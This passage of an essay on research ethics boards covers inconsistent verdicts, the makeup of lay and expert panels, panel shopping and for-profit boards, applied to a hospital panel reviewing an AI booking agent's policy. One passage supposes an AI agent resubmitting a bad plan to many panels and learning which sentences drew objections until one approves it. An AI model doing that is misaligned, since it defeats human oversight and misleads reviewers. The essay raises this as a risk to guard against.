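The most discouraging result comes from the American committees that review experiments on animals. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, recruited a random sample of 50 committees. Each submitted the three animal behaviour protocols it had reviewed most recently, and another committee in the sample reviewed them again, so each of the 150 protocols received two independent verdicts. The committees could approve a protocol as written, approve it with conditions, defer it until they had more information, or reject it.

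The two sets of verdicts were statistically unrelated. The second committee approved most of the protocols that the first had disapproved. According to *Reports and comments*, a summary in the journal *Animal Welfare*, agreement was no better than chance at any level of severity, including for the most painful procedures.

The second reviews tended to be harsher than the first, which could make committees look less consistent than they are. Plous and Herzog concluded that this didn't fully account for the result. If every second committee had been exactly one step stricter, the verdicts would rarely have matched, but the protocols rated worst the first time would still have been rated worst the second time. The reviews didn't show this pattern. However, the first review was a real decision by the researchers' own institution, while the second was part of a study. A committee may well know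 things about its own laboratories that aren't in the protocol.

The protocols may have contributed to the disagreement. Reviewers judged 61% of them to be hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. Two committees that can't tell what will happen to the animals may guess differently. *Emotions and Ethical Decision-Making in Animal Ethics Committees* cites the same study for low consensus within committees as well as between them, so a committee's verdict could depend on which members attended.

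The two groups of boards worked in different countries, under different rules and on different kinds of study, and the interval around the English kappa includes zero. These results therefore don't show that boards for human research are reliable while boards for animal research are not.

### How old the evidence is

These measurements are old but still the best available. The American animal study is from 2001, the three English committees did their reviews in 2004 and 2005, and the WHEAT results came out in 2016. No controlled replication seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026.

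English committees may have improved since then. The Health Research Authority has introduced templates and training and has run more than 20 shared-review exercises, over which the committees' verdicts have become more alike, though their reasons still vary widely. The kappa of 0.29 is therefore not a reliable description of English committees today.

Recent studies mostly survey people about disagreement instead of measuring it. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* (Noronha, Cherian and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 106 researchers and 136 committee members with experience of trials at several hospitals. In India each hospital's committee normally reviews such a trial separately. In the survey, 42% of the researchers and 32% of the committee members said it was difficult to harmonise recommendations with other committees, and around seven in ten of each group said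 that the committees at different sites didn't communicate with one another. The percentages are rough, because the survey reached people through professional networks and only about 12% of those invited directly replied. The survey shows that people still complain about conflicting advice, but it didn't measure how often committees disagree.

### Whether inconsistency is a fault

Angell and colleagues distinguish two explanations for conflicting verdicts. Committees may be careless, irrational or self-interested, which are faults they should correct, or they may make different moral judgements, which could be unavoidable or even desirable. The studies above contain both kinds of disagreement, which aren't always easy to tell apart.

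In some of these disagreements, at least one committee was plainly wrong. Committees in the herbal medicine exercise disagreed about what "storage" means in the Human Tissue Act, the British law on keeping human samples. That is a legal question, and the answer shouldn't depend on which committee a researcher asks.

Missing information also causes disagreement, and it isn't always the committee's fault. In *Approved Ambiguities*, Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues (2025) studied applications for animal research in Sweden and how committees handled the information in them. They point out that a committee can't carry out the review the law requires if it can't weigh the harm to the animals against the project's benefit.

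Boards may also lack preparation. American regulators have given them little guidance on how to weigh risks against benefits, according to *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Baugh, Bolcic‐Jankovic and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed 148 people who chaired or helped to chair boards, asking about early trials, in which patients with a condition receive a drug for the first time. Some 91% said their board did an excellent or very good job of weighing risks and benefits, yet 38% didn't consider their board "very prepared" to analyse the risks to participants. Boards that reviewed more of these trials reported being better prepared. The survey didn't compare verdicts, but some inconsistency is to be expected if each board has to invent its own method.

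Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* warns that financial pressure could create a market for boards that understate risks. GAO once tested for this danger with an undercover application. None of the studies that compared verdicts can show how much of the disagreement came from self-interest.

That leaves moral disagreement, and the three refusals in the WHEAT trial look like a case of it. Gale and colleagues might not entirely agree, since they argue that opt-out consent fits national guidance for trials of this kind, that parents had helped design the trial, and that the three committees gave too little weight to the parents' views. But a committee can know the guidance, listen to the parents and still believe that nobody should enter a baby in a trial without explicit consent.

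WHEAT also suggests a way to separate the causes, which is to give each panel the facts and arguments that persuaded the others and see whether it changes its verdict. The committee that accepted opt-out consent after seeing more evidence had probably lacked information. The two that read the replies and still refused probably had a different view of consent. A developer could do the same with two panels that disagree about the booking policy, although a panel that changes its verdict may have been worn down rather than persuaded.

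The best argument for removing the remaining moral differences is fairness. If two studies carry the same risk, patients in one shouldn't get less protection because of where the application happened to go, and researchers shouldn't have to depend on luck either. The differences also take time and money to deal with. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* says some variation is to be expected, but describes sponsors and investigators scrambling to meet requirements that sometimes conflict.

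*Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) describes a dilemma for anyone who regularly has to make complicated moral decisions. Following something like an algorithm guarantees consistency but leaves out many things that matter morally, while using discretion lets those things in but makes the decisions less consistent. The article compares boards with criminal courts and favors discretion, with safeguards to improve consistency.

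The booking agent could face the same choice. A rule that gives a worse slot to anyone who misses two appointments is consistent, but it treats a patient who forgot the same as one who was looking after his sick wife. A reviewer with discretion could treat the two patients differently, though another reviewer might not.

Making boards agree would also require somebody to set the standard. A very protective standard would block research that could help patients, and a very permissive one would expose participants to more danger. If a government office set it, the boards would no longer be giving an independent opinion, which is much of the reason for having them. The majority's verdict isn't a safe standard either, because the majority can be wrong. And if all boards followed the same mistaken rule, no board would dissent and draw attention to the mistake. The same objection applies to replacing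 the panel with a language model, even if its answers are consistent.

Boards sometimes disagree because they protect different people. Harvard Medical School gives the example of a risk that participants will lose the ability to do strenuous exercise. A board at a site that serves soldiers may reasonably take this risk more seriously than one whose patients are mostly elderly. Similarly, the board of a hospital with good public transport and that of a rural hospital with two buses a day could reach different verdicts on the booking policy without either being wrong.

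On balance I think the case for discretion is stronger, but it justifies less variation than its defenders sometimes suggest. It doesn't excuse misreading a statute, overlooking a risk or understating one to please a sponsor. Discretion also works much better when boards explain their decisions. Harvard Medical School argues that variation seems arbitrary to outsiders mainly because boards rarely make their reasons public, and proposes that boards review one another's decisions. Gale and colleagues want a searchable collection of past decisions. Under either proposal, a board could still depart from what others have done, but it would have to notice that it was doing so.

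### Asking only one board

Regulators have instead mostly dealt with the problem by having fewer boards review each study. In Britain, a single committee now reviews each multi-site study. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, announced a similar policy in June 2016 for the studies it funds. Before that, federal rules required a separate review at each site.

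There are good practical reasons for a single review. *IRB challenges in multisite studies*, a case report from Ireland, cites a national study that lost six to eight months to multiple applications. With a single board, researchers also get one list of demands instead of 12 lists that may contradict one another.

Britain's single approval system largely hides the inconsistency between committees, as Gale and colleagues say. If the WHEAT team had applied in the ordinary way, it would have received one verdict. Judging by the 12 it did receive, the chance of approval was about three in four. Neither the team nor the committee would have known that other committees disagreed.

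Relying on a single review also tempts applicants to try again after a refusal. Gale and colleagues suggest that researchers who still think a refusal unjustified should resubmit to another committee with a detailed defence, which the Health Research Authority's guidance allows. This is a sensible remedy for a bad decision, but it can become panel shopping, where applicants try several panels to get the verdict they want. Nine WHEAT committees approved and three refused, so an applicant who could try two of them would have had a 95% chance of at least one approval. An AI agent could prepare new applications with very little effort, so its developer would need to make sure each panel knew about earlier refusals.

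The hospital could find out whether panels disagree about the booking policy by sending it to two or three of them before adopting it. If they all approved, that would be modest evidence that the verdict didn't depend on the choice of members. If they split, the hospital would at least know that its decision was contested. Using several panels costs more than using one, so it makes most sense for a policy that will affect thousands of patients.

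Another possibility is a joint review, in which representatives of every hospital's committee meet and reach a common decision. Noronha and colleagues asked committee members and researchers about this option. It was the committee members' favourite, with 32% support, about the same as the 31% who preferred to keep separate reviews. Researchers were more inclined to let one hospital's committee take the lead. A joint review would at least require the representatives to hear one another's reasons, but 56% of the committee members and 63% of the researchers expected disagreements in such a meeting to be difficult to resolve.

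## Choosing the members: experts, lay people and those affected

Ethics boards probably disagree about the same study partly because they have different members. Whoever assembles a panel for an AI system has to divide the seats among specialists, lay members and affected members, who would bear the consequences of the decision. Researchers have recorded ethics boards' meetings to find out what each group contributes.

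### What lay members do in meetings

Under American rules, a board needs only five members, including at least one with mainly nonscientific concerns and at least one with no ties to the institution. One person can meet both requirements. Boards usually call these people community members, even if they have little involvement in any community.

For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues taped 17 meetings at large medical research centres and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Boards assign each study to one or more reviewers, who examine it before the meeting. Community members were seldom the lead reviewer and were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they took less part than other members in those positions but were more likely to raise confidentiality. They played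 a markedly greater role when the board hadn't assigned them the study, and concentrated then on what the consent form told participants.

An unassigned member can stand out without saying much, though. In *The Silent Majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied meetings at eight of the 25 American medical centres that receive the most federal research money. Chairs and lead reviewers contributed substantially to the discussion of each study, and everyone else contributed little. Some surveys have found that boards average 15 or more members, so Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards could work equally well. That may be right, but counting contributions doesn't measure their value. A member who says nothing about ten studies and then spots a serious danger in the eleventh is worth having on the board.

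In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a survey of review boards at the National Institutes of Health, nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists said their primary duty was checking the consent form. This is useful because a doctor who knows all the words can't easily tell which ones will confuse a patient. But a lay member who checks only the form leaves the scientists to judge the rest of the study.

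The wider research shows the same pattern. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies from around the world, all published by early 2022. Several describe physicians and scientists dominating discussions, and lay members relying heavily on their opinions about everything except the consent form. One study compared nonscientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, which researchers set up to learn from the people they study. The nonscientists thought they lacked expertise, while the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their own communities.

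The two groups' job descriptions probably contributed to why they felt so different, though a single comparison can't establish this. A "nonscientist" joins a board because she lacks scientific expertise, while an advisory board member joins because of something she knows. A patient invited onto a hospital's panel as a layperson may wait for the statistician to speak first. If the hospital invites her because she knows why people miss appointments, she has a reason to correct the statistician.

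Committees that review animal experiments have similar problems. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 studies published since late 2012, and those that examined membership found it tilted towards biomedical researchers and vets. One study tracked who spoke in 87 discussions at ten American committees. Scientists made most of the comments because there were so many of them, though each said less on average than the other members. A developer can prevent such dominance by giving specialists fewer seats. Vets and chairs made the most comments per person, and whoever presented a study influenced the discussion by choosing which topics to raise.

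Other members found it hard to have any influence. In Swedish interviews that Milford and colleagues describe, some felt excluded because of their personality, their lack of knowledge or their apparent emotion. The lay members who were there to speak for animals had the worst experience. The hospital's panel could have the same problem, since a patient describing how she came to miss a cancer check may well be upset, and the others could discount what she knows because of it.

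Professional background also affects which questions a committee asks. Reviewers of animal research are supposed to consider whether a study could replace the animals with another method, use fewer of them, or reduce their suffering. Committees discuss suffering most and replacement least. Milford and colleagues suggest that vets know how to reduce suffering, while few members know much about the alternatives to animals. Similarly, a booking panel full of data scientists might spend its meeting on how to better predict who will miss an appointment, and never ask whether the hospital should use such predictions.

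### Whom a lay member represents

The American rules exclude some people from serving as lay members but give little guidance on whom lay members should represent. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, Klitzman interviewed 46 people from boards at 34 institutions between 2007 and 2009 and found them confused about this. Some thought these members should represent research participants, while others accepted anyone who could give an outside view of a study. Most of the interviewees were chairs or administrators and only one was a nonscientific member, so the study mainly shows how boards see their lay members.

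Boards often found these members by word of mouth, sometimes with odd results. One board's community members included a medical malpractice lawyer and a retired director of research. On another, a former administrator of the board had become its chair and then its community member, while managing the office of a company whose studies the board reviewed. Butcher (2020) describes his own similar path in *Community Member's Perspective*. He was a retired research scientist who had spent 25 years on boards representing scientists' needs, and he joined another board as a member of the public after talking to his doctor, who headed it.

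People like these can be excellent reviewers because they understand the study, and Butcher had submitted proposals to boards himself. But they give a board more of the knowledge it already has. A developer could make the same mistake by filling its "public" seats with articulate people who follow AI closely, because they are easy to find and pleasant to work with.

Choosing someone from the right group doesn't solve the problem either. One board relied on an American Indian member for advice on research with Indian communities, and later found that this person knew little about the culture. Some clergy on another board told their congregations about the studies and helped recruit participants. Klitzman points out that this isn't the intent of the rules and can create a conflict of interest.

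Even well-educated lay members can feel out of place. Klitzman cites a survey by Sengupta and Lo of 32 nonscientific or unaffiliated members. Of these, 72% had advanced degrees, but 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists. They had served for more than eight years on average, so the survey would have missed people who felt this way and left early.

A rule requiring lay members may not produce any. Kudaibergenova and Jain (2026), in *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, examined 138 applications to a public health committee whose procedures called for lay members. They found none taking part, although about half of the reviewers were not identified in the records. The committee rejected no applications in those five years, but committees with lay members also prefer asking for changes to refusing, so the lack of rejections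 shouldn't be blamed on the missing lay members.

### How far the membership changes the answer

None of this shows that different members would have reached different verdicts. Tumilty and colleagues found few studies of how membership affects boards' decisions, and none on the effect of including the perspectives of people who have taken part in research. The clearest experiments come from machine learning, where researchers can change the membership and hold everything else fixed.

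In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used online comments that thousands of people had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard classifier learns one combined answer from such ratings, which favours the largest group. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment. A user could then specify the race, gender and politics of 12 jurors, and the system would draw matching raters from the data, predict their ratings and combine them.

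An invented example shows how this can change the outcome. Suppose the jury removes a comment if its average rating is above 1. Nine jurors would rate the comment 0.5, and three, from the group it insults, would rate it 2. The average is (9 × 0.5 + 3 × 2) / 12, or 0.875, so the comment stays up. If two people from the insulted group replace two of the nine, the average becomes (7 × 0.5 + 5 × 2) / 12, or 1.125, and the jury removes the comment even though nobody has changed their mind. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that searches for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a decision, which is a good way to see how much a verdict depends on who is on the jury.

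They also asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the share they had among the original raters, and most deliberately included the groups that the comments attacked. The resulting juries classified 14% of the comments differently from the standard classifier. The choice of members may not explain all of that difference, because the jury system also predicted individual opinions better than the classifier did.

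Their tests of the model are at least as useful to someone choosing a panel. The standard classifier's predictions of how a person would rate a comment were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the person's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding what the model had learned about that particular person reduced it to 0.61. Group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. A developer can learn something about a panel member's views from knowing that she is a patient, a woman or under 30, but much more from getting to know her as an individual.

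In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of raters changes how a language model behaves. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, then trained separate copies of seven models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that were about 3 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar.

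These differences are real but fairly small, and another language model did the scoring. They show that the choice of raters affects a model, but they don't show which raters were right. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure similar to kappa.

In both experiments people gave their ratings alone, so the results can't predict what would happen in a meeting. An affected member might say nothing, or she might explain her situation well enough to persuade the other eight, which would make her seat matter more than these figures suggest. Still, the results are a strong argument against giving a whole group one seat, because one person is a poor guide to the rest of the group.

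### A small panel or a large public sample

If nine people can't represent everybody, a developer might prefer to ask thousands. OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people on its Model Spec, and other projects have been much larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), whose data Meta hosts, surveyed people in five countries, with samples that matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Ali and colleagues report that it had 15,000 participants, whose preferences varied significantly more than the answers of 21 leading language models.

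A random sample of 1,000 patients can measure how common an opinion is. If 60% of them dislike the booking policy, the true figure is probably within about 3 percentage points of that. With nine patients, the margin would be more than 30 points. A panel that splits five to four therefore provides almost no information about what the public thinks, and a developer shouldn't present it as if it did.

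Large samples are also better at finding unusual problems. Suppose one in 20 of the patients who miss appointments does so because the last bus leaves before the late clinics end. If the hospital picks three patients who missed appointments at random for its panel, the chance that at least one has this problem is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If it surveys 100 of them, the chance is over 99%. But the hospital will only learn about the bus if the survey lets patients explain in their own words why they missed their appointments.

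Surveys often ask people to choose between ready-made answers instead, and those answers can leave out some views. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that when a model generated the options in the usual way, traditional values were under-represented among them. Training a model on people's choices between these options then did little better than chance at teaching it such values. When the options differed more from one another, the trained models won around 70–90% of comparisons. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it asked patients only whether to keep the present system or reward reliable attendance, since many of them might prefer help with transport.

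Public input can also improve a model without making it less capable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project that used public deliberation to choose a model's training principles. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests such as mathematics. This is encouraging evidence for using public input to choose broad principles, but a booking policy needs people who will study the details.

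Members of a small panel can read the whole proposal, ask the agent questions, suggest an alternative and look at the revised version a month later. *Refining a Video and Text Message Intervention* describes a project for recent survivors of sexual assault. With a limited budget, the researchers chose to recruit five survivors and meet them often instead of meeting a larger group a few times. They found that the small group gave each member time to speak and to discuss suggestions with the others.

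The hospital should use both, starting with the survey. It could ask a few hundred patients why they have missed appointments and what would have helped, and give the answers to the panel. An AI agent could read thousands of answers, which no committee has time to do, but it would be summarising objections to its own plan. A panel member should therefore read a random sample of the original answers.

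### Size, duties and pay

No study has found the best size for a panel. English committees have up to 18 members, while the Kyrgyz committee reviewed applications in groups of five to nine. Tumilty and colleagues cite work suggesting that a large committee may not decide any better if some members stay silent, and that consulting outside experts on particular questions may help more. But a panel of five with only one patient loses the patient perspective if she is absent. Nine is a reasonable compromise because it leaves room for several affected members and is small enough for everyone to speak.

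A panel with room for both should include affected members and lay members, because neither can replace the other. Affected members know things that outsiders don't, but they have a stake in the result. Lay members with no stake can ask whether the policy would seem reasonable to a stranger, but they may lack first-hand experience, such as waiting for a hospital bus. Tumilty and colleagues quote international guidelines for health research that recommend including community members or patients' representatives, and ideally also people who have taken part in research.

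A more radical option is the University of Utah's Panel C, an ethics panel of community members who are neither scientists nor affiliated with the university (CARE-Q, 2025). Such a panel has no scientists among its members to defer to, but it needs someone to explain the technical parts of a proposal, and that person could gain much of the influence that scientists have on an ordinary board. When an AI system makes the proposal, the person explaining it shouldn't be the system's developer.

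Each member of a mixed panel needs a specific job. The trade article *Best practices to engender a more balanced IRB input* recommends pairing a scientist with a nonscientist to review each study, because both then have to speak. But in the meetings that Lidz and colleagues taped, community members took less part than others even as assigned reviewers, which suggests that pairing isn't enough. They may do better with a question they are well placed to answer than with a whole technical document. *Enhancing the contributions of community IRB members*, from PRIM&R, an American organisation for people who work in research ethics, proposes one-page plain-language summaries and experienced members as mentors. These ideas are sensible and cheap, but they are practitioners' advice rather than experimental results.

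Training matters too, and Klitzman found that most community members got little or none. One institution with about 220 board members hired a full-time person to recruit and train them. A hospital with a single panel doesn't need a full-time person, but someone should spend an hour with each new member going through a past case.

Boards and committees differ in whether they pay their members. Some of the boards in Klitzman's study paid their community members but not their other members. *Discrimination among American Indian and Alaska Native people* describes a project that paid its advisory board for their time and expertise. The board was made up of six Indigenous people in the Denver area, who met two or three times a year over several years. English committees rely on volunteers.

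The case for paying members is especially strong at the hospital. Some patients miss appointments because they can't afford to take time off work, and they can't afford to attend unpaid meetings either. Without pay, the panel would tend to attract retired people, who are probably the least likely to lose out under the policy. Payment gives members a financial tie to the hospital, so the fee should be modest and the same whatever they decide.

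The hospital also has to choose which professions to include. Some research supports including ethicists. In one study that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed, people viewed the bioethicists on boards favourably and said that they helped to evaluate studies and taught other members. Other researchers have observed that boards do very little explicit ethical analysis, as would be expected if few members have any training in it. The case for including lawyers is harder to judge, because none of the 38 studies in the review discussed legal expertise.

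### Nine people for the booking policy

The table lists nine members for the hospital's panel and the question each should answer first. Members can comment on everything, but the others would expect each to speak on one particular subject.

| Member | First question |
|---|---|
| Patient who has missed appointments through illness | Would a worse slot have made it harder to come? |
| Patient who has missed appointments because of work | Which times are impossible, and how much notice is enough? |
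| Relative who brings a patient to the clinic | What happens when the carer can't come? |
| Patient who nearly always attends | How much would a better slot help? |
| Lay member with no ties to the hospital | Could the hospital explain this policy to a stranger? |
| Booking clerk | What do patients say when they cancel or fail to come? |
| Clinic nurse | Which patients come to harm if they wait longer? |
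| Statistician from outside the hospital | Could the policy cause the absences it predicts? |
| Ethicist | Is it fair to treat patients according to a prediction? |

The first three members come from the group that would bear the burden. They have far more seats than their share of patients would justify, but the panel isn't meant to measure public opinion, which the survey can do better. Three people with different reasons for missing appointments are harder to dismiss than one, and none of them has to speak for the whole group. The hospital would have to recruit them by telephone or through community groups, because people who miss appointments are harder to find in its waiting room.

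The patient who nearly always attends would gain from the policy and can explain why. Without this member, the panel might see the policy only as a punishment.

The lay member should also be the chair. Chairs strongly influence discussions, so the job should go to someone who has nothing to gain or lose from the policy and no profession to defend. The chair also needs experience of running meetings and a willingness to interrupt a talkative expert. The hospital shouldn't give this seat to a retired doctor, however helpful and available.

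The booking clerk hears more excuses than almost anyone and knows better than most people which are true. The clerk also knows how the system works in practice, including any informal favours that staff already do for patients in difficulty. But the clerk works for the hospital and may hesitate to criticise a policy that managers like. The nurse has the same problem, but the panel needs someone who can tell a dangerous delay from a merely annoying one. A doctor could do this too, though the other members would probably defer to a doctor more.

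The statistician has to come from outside because the panel would otherwise have only the agent's account of its own predictions. Checking that account is a technical job, and eight other intelligent people could easily miss a flaw in it. The panel has an ethicist because someone should notice if its reasons contradict each other, or if it has spent an hour on reminders and never discussed fairness. This seat is the easiest to question, given the doubts about whether ethicists reach better verdicts than other people.

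The panel doesn't include the managers, the agent's developer or a lawyer. The managers can decide what to do with the panel's advice, so they don't need a vote on the advice itself. The developer should answer the panel's questions and then leave. A lawyer should tell the panel whether the policy could unlawfully disadvantage disabled patients, but that is a legal question and can be answered in writing.

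The four patient and family members know about this policy in particular, so they may have no more to contribute than anyone else if the agent later proposes to replace interpreters with translation software. Gordon and colleagues describe juries in which six seats stay the same and the other six change with the subject. The hospital could likewise keep the chair, the clerk, the nurse, the statistician and the ethicist, and give the other four seats to patients who use interpreters.

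## Who appoints the panel, and how panels lose their independence

The hospital has a list of nine seats, but someone still has to choose who fills them. If the booking agent or the managers who want the policy do the choosing, their choice could settle the verdict before the panel meets. An applicant who can choose between whole panels has the same power. American investigators once showed how well this practice, called panel shopping, can work.

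### A fictitious device and three boards

Between January 2008 and March 2009, investigators from the GAO, the congressional audit office, invented a company, a researcher and a medical device, and asked three real ethics boards for permission to test the device on women. Kutz reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research* (2009).

The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery. It matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The investigators wrote the protocol from material they found on the internet, left parts of it vague, and forged the researcher's CV and medical licence. They then looked for independent boards, which don't belong to the institution doing the research, and picked three that asked for relatively little paperwork at the start.

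The first board wanted the consent form rewritten so that a ten-year-old could read it. Once the investigators had done this, the board voted unanimously to approve the study. The board's minutes called the device "probably very safe". The investigators had said that the FDA had already cleared it for sale, and nobody checked the agency's online database, which had no record of the device. The board also never asked to see the animal tests mentioned in the protocol.

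The second board did ask for the animal results. Its manager later said she had worried about infection, and an employee called the protocol "junk". The third board asked when and where the testing would happen, and requested the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. Its members voted unanimously to reject the study, and one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators didn't have the expertise to answer either board, so they withdrew both applications before any further review.

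Asking for a document that the protocol mentions takes no great expertise, and it was enough to defeat the second application. But none of the three stricter boards questioned the forged CV or licence.

A test of three boards can't show what share of American boards would have approved the device, especially since GAO chose boards with light paperwork. But a dishonest company would probably choose boards the same way, so the test is a fairly good imitation of such a company shopping for approval.

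GAO also invented an ethics board, with a website, a mailbox and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it a protocol, hoping to add a clinic to a trial that involved invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired. The federal health department registered the board without checking whether it existed. GAO could have used the board to approve its fictitious device. The department had three employees handling about 300 registrations a month and 300 other applications.

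According to GAO, the department has since added a notice to its website that registration does not indicate whether a board is competent. The board that approved the device agreed to stop taking new studies of FDA-regulated products and later closed.

### What a second or third attempt is worth

The British exercise on herbal medicine, in which 15 committees considered the same trial, makes it possible to estimate what shopping would have gained the researchers. Six of the 15 refused. A researcher who applied to one committee at random would therefore have had a 40% chance of a refusal. After one refusal, five of the remaining 14 committees would also refuse, and after two, four of the remaining 13. The chance that three committees in a row would refuse is

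6/15 × 5/14 × 4/13 ≈ 0.044, or 4.4%.

| Committees tried | Chance that all refuse | Chance that at least one does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 98.9% |

On average the researcher would need only 1.6 applications to find a committee that didn't refuse.

A researcher who avoided a refusal still wouldn't have approval. The other nine committees all gave provisional opinions, so the researcher would have had to make changes or answer questions, and some of the nine might have refused after reading the answers. The calculation also assumes that the researcher picks committees at random and that no committee knows about earlier refusals. A researcher who knew which committees were lenient would do better than the table suggests, while a committee that knew about two refusals would probably examine the application more closely.

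An AI agent can get even a bad plan past a panel by trying enough panels. If nine in ten panels would refuse the plan and there are plenty to try, it has a 10% chance of getting through in one attempt, 65% in ten and 88% in twenty. An AI agent could easily make that many attempts, and it could learn from each refusal which sentences had drawn objections.

Some second attempts are reasonable. A researcher who fixes the flaw a board found should be able to apply again, and so should the booking agent if it adds an exemption for ill patients. The next panel needs to know whether the plan has changed or only its description.

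### The market in ethics boards

American drug companies can choose a board that suits them from the start, so they often don't need to try several. Independent boards made up only about 2% of the boards in the country, but GAO found that they reviewed 25% of the drug research in an FDA database in 2012 and 48% in 2021. These figures are approximate, because investigators send the FDA the data voluntarily and the pandemic disrupted university and hospital boards in the last two years of that period. GAO's category of independent boards also includes some non-profit ones.

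Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, have merged many of these boards. Two companies backed by such firms, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed in 2021.

Speed is a large part of independent boards' appeal. Of the boards that GAO interviewed, two independent ones said they took about three weeks from application to final approval, while two attached to institutions said they took about 18. Independent boards meet more often and can pay their members and hire staff, so a quick review isn't necessarily careless. But asking questions takes time, so if companies keep choosing the fastest board, boards that ask more questions could lose business even if no company set out to find a lenient one.

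Ownership ties a panel more directly to the companies whose work it reviews. The New York Times' *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research* (2025) reported that the parent company of Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drug Ozempic, bought a stake in WCG, a company that reviews the ethics of drug trials, in late 2019. WCG reviewed 17 Novo trials in about seven years before the purchase and at least 46 in the six years after it. Two officials of the parent company joined WCG's board of directors. WCG now earns more from helping companies run trials than from reviewing them.

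The increase looks bad, but Novo was testing its main drug against several new diseases in those years and might have hired WCG more often anyway. The reviews are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether WCG treated Novo gently. WCG has denied a conflict of interest and told regulators that it keeps its commercial interests separate from its ethics reviews. Three former Advarra employees described quotas for processing consent forms, which the company denies.

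Companies may soon have more say over who reviews their trials. The FDA has proposed that a single board review each trial it regulates with several American sites. In *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency*, Riddle, who works for Advarra, which stands to gain, expects this to give the sponsor the final say over the choice of board. The proposal doesn't specify who chooses the board, according to a comment reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. For federally funded research, the funding agency names the board or accepts the one that the lead institution proposes. As of June 2026, the FDA's change still needed formal rulemaking, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026).

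### The case for boards that charge

The European Union doesn't accept for-profit ethics boards, according to *Requirements and special considerations for drug trials with children across six jurisdictions*. Whether it is right not to is the subject of a debate between Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliot (2006), in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*

Emanuel defends the paid boards, arguing that people should judge a board by the quality of its reviews and that no data linked quality to profit. University boards have conflicts too, since their members review their colleagues' work and their institutions want the money and prestige that research brings. He also notes that four of the first eight organisations to receive full accreditation were for-profit boards. Regulators had suspended research at several famous universities but had never suspended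 a for-profit board, and the FDA had sent one warning letter to for-profit boards and hundreds to other boards.

The warning letters are weaker evidence than they seem, because there were far fewer for-profit boards to warn. Regulators also haven't watched independent boards very closely. An FDA assessment completed in 2024 found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research the agency regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. GAO reports that the FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

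Lemmens and Elliott reply that they object to how for-profit boards are paid, not to their tax status. The company under review pays the board's whole fee and can hire another board if it dislikes the result. They accept that university boards have conflicts of interest but don't see that as a reason to add another. They also cite a press report that Western, a large for-profit board that later became part of WCG, once reversed a decision under pressure from a sponsor, using a panel made up mostly of substitute members.

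That is one reported case, and nobody has compared the verdicts of paid and unpaid boards on the same studies, so it remains unproven that payment or ownership generally changes verdicts. Emanuel is right about the lack of data, but the critics have the stronger argument about design. A fee does much less harm if the applicant can't choose who receives it. A hospital that pays its panel but can't replace it would have less influence over the verdict than one that can dismiss its unpaid panel.

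### Ties of money and friendship

Individual members can have financial ties too, even on university boards. Eric Campbell's research group at Massachusetts General Hospital surveyed board members at leading American medical schools and hospitals in 2005 and 2014. In the first survey, 574 of 893 people replied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials*.

Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues (2015) report in *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* that 37% of members of academic review boards had a financial relationship with industry in 2005 and 32% did in 2014, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the same period, the share of members who felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study fell from 19% to 10%, and the share of members with conflicts of interest who always disclosed their ties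 rose from 55% to 80%.

Disclosing a conflict didn't always stop a review board member from voting. Medical Xpress' *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015) reports that in 2014 a quarter of members with conflicts said they had voted on a study in which they had one, which federal rules forbid. The survey also counted a tie to a sponsor's competitor as a conflict, so a conflicted member might want a study to fail. More members had noticed bias against industry in the way colleagues presented studies (14%) than bias in its favour (8%).

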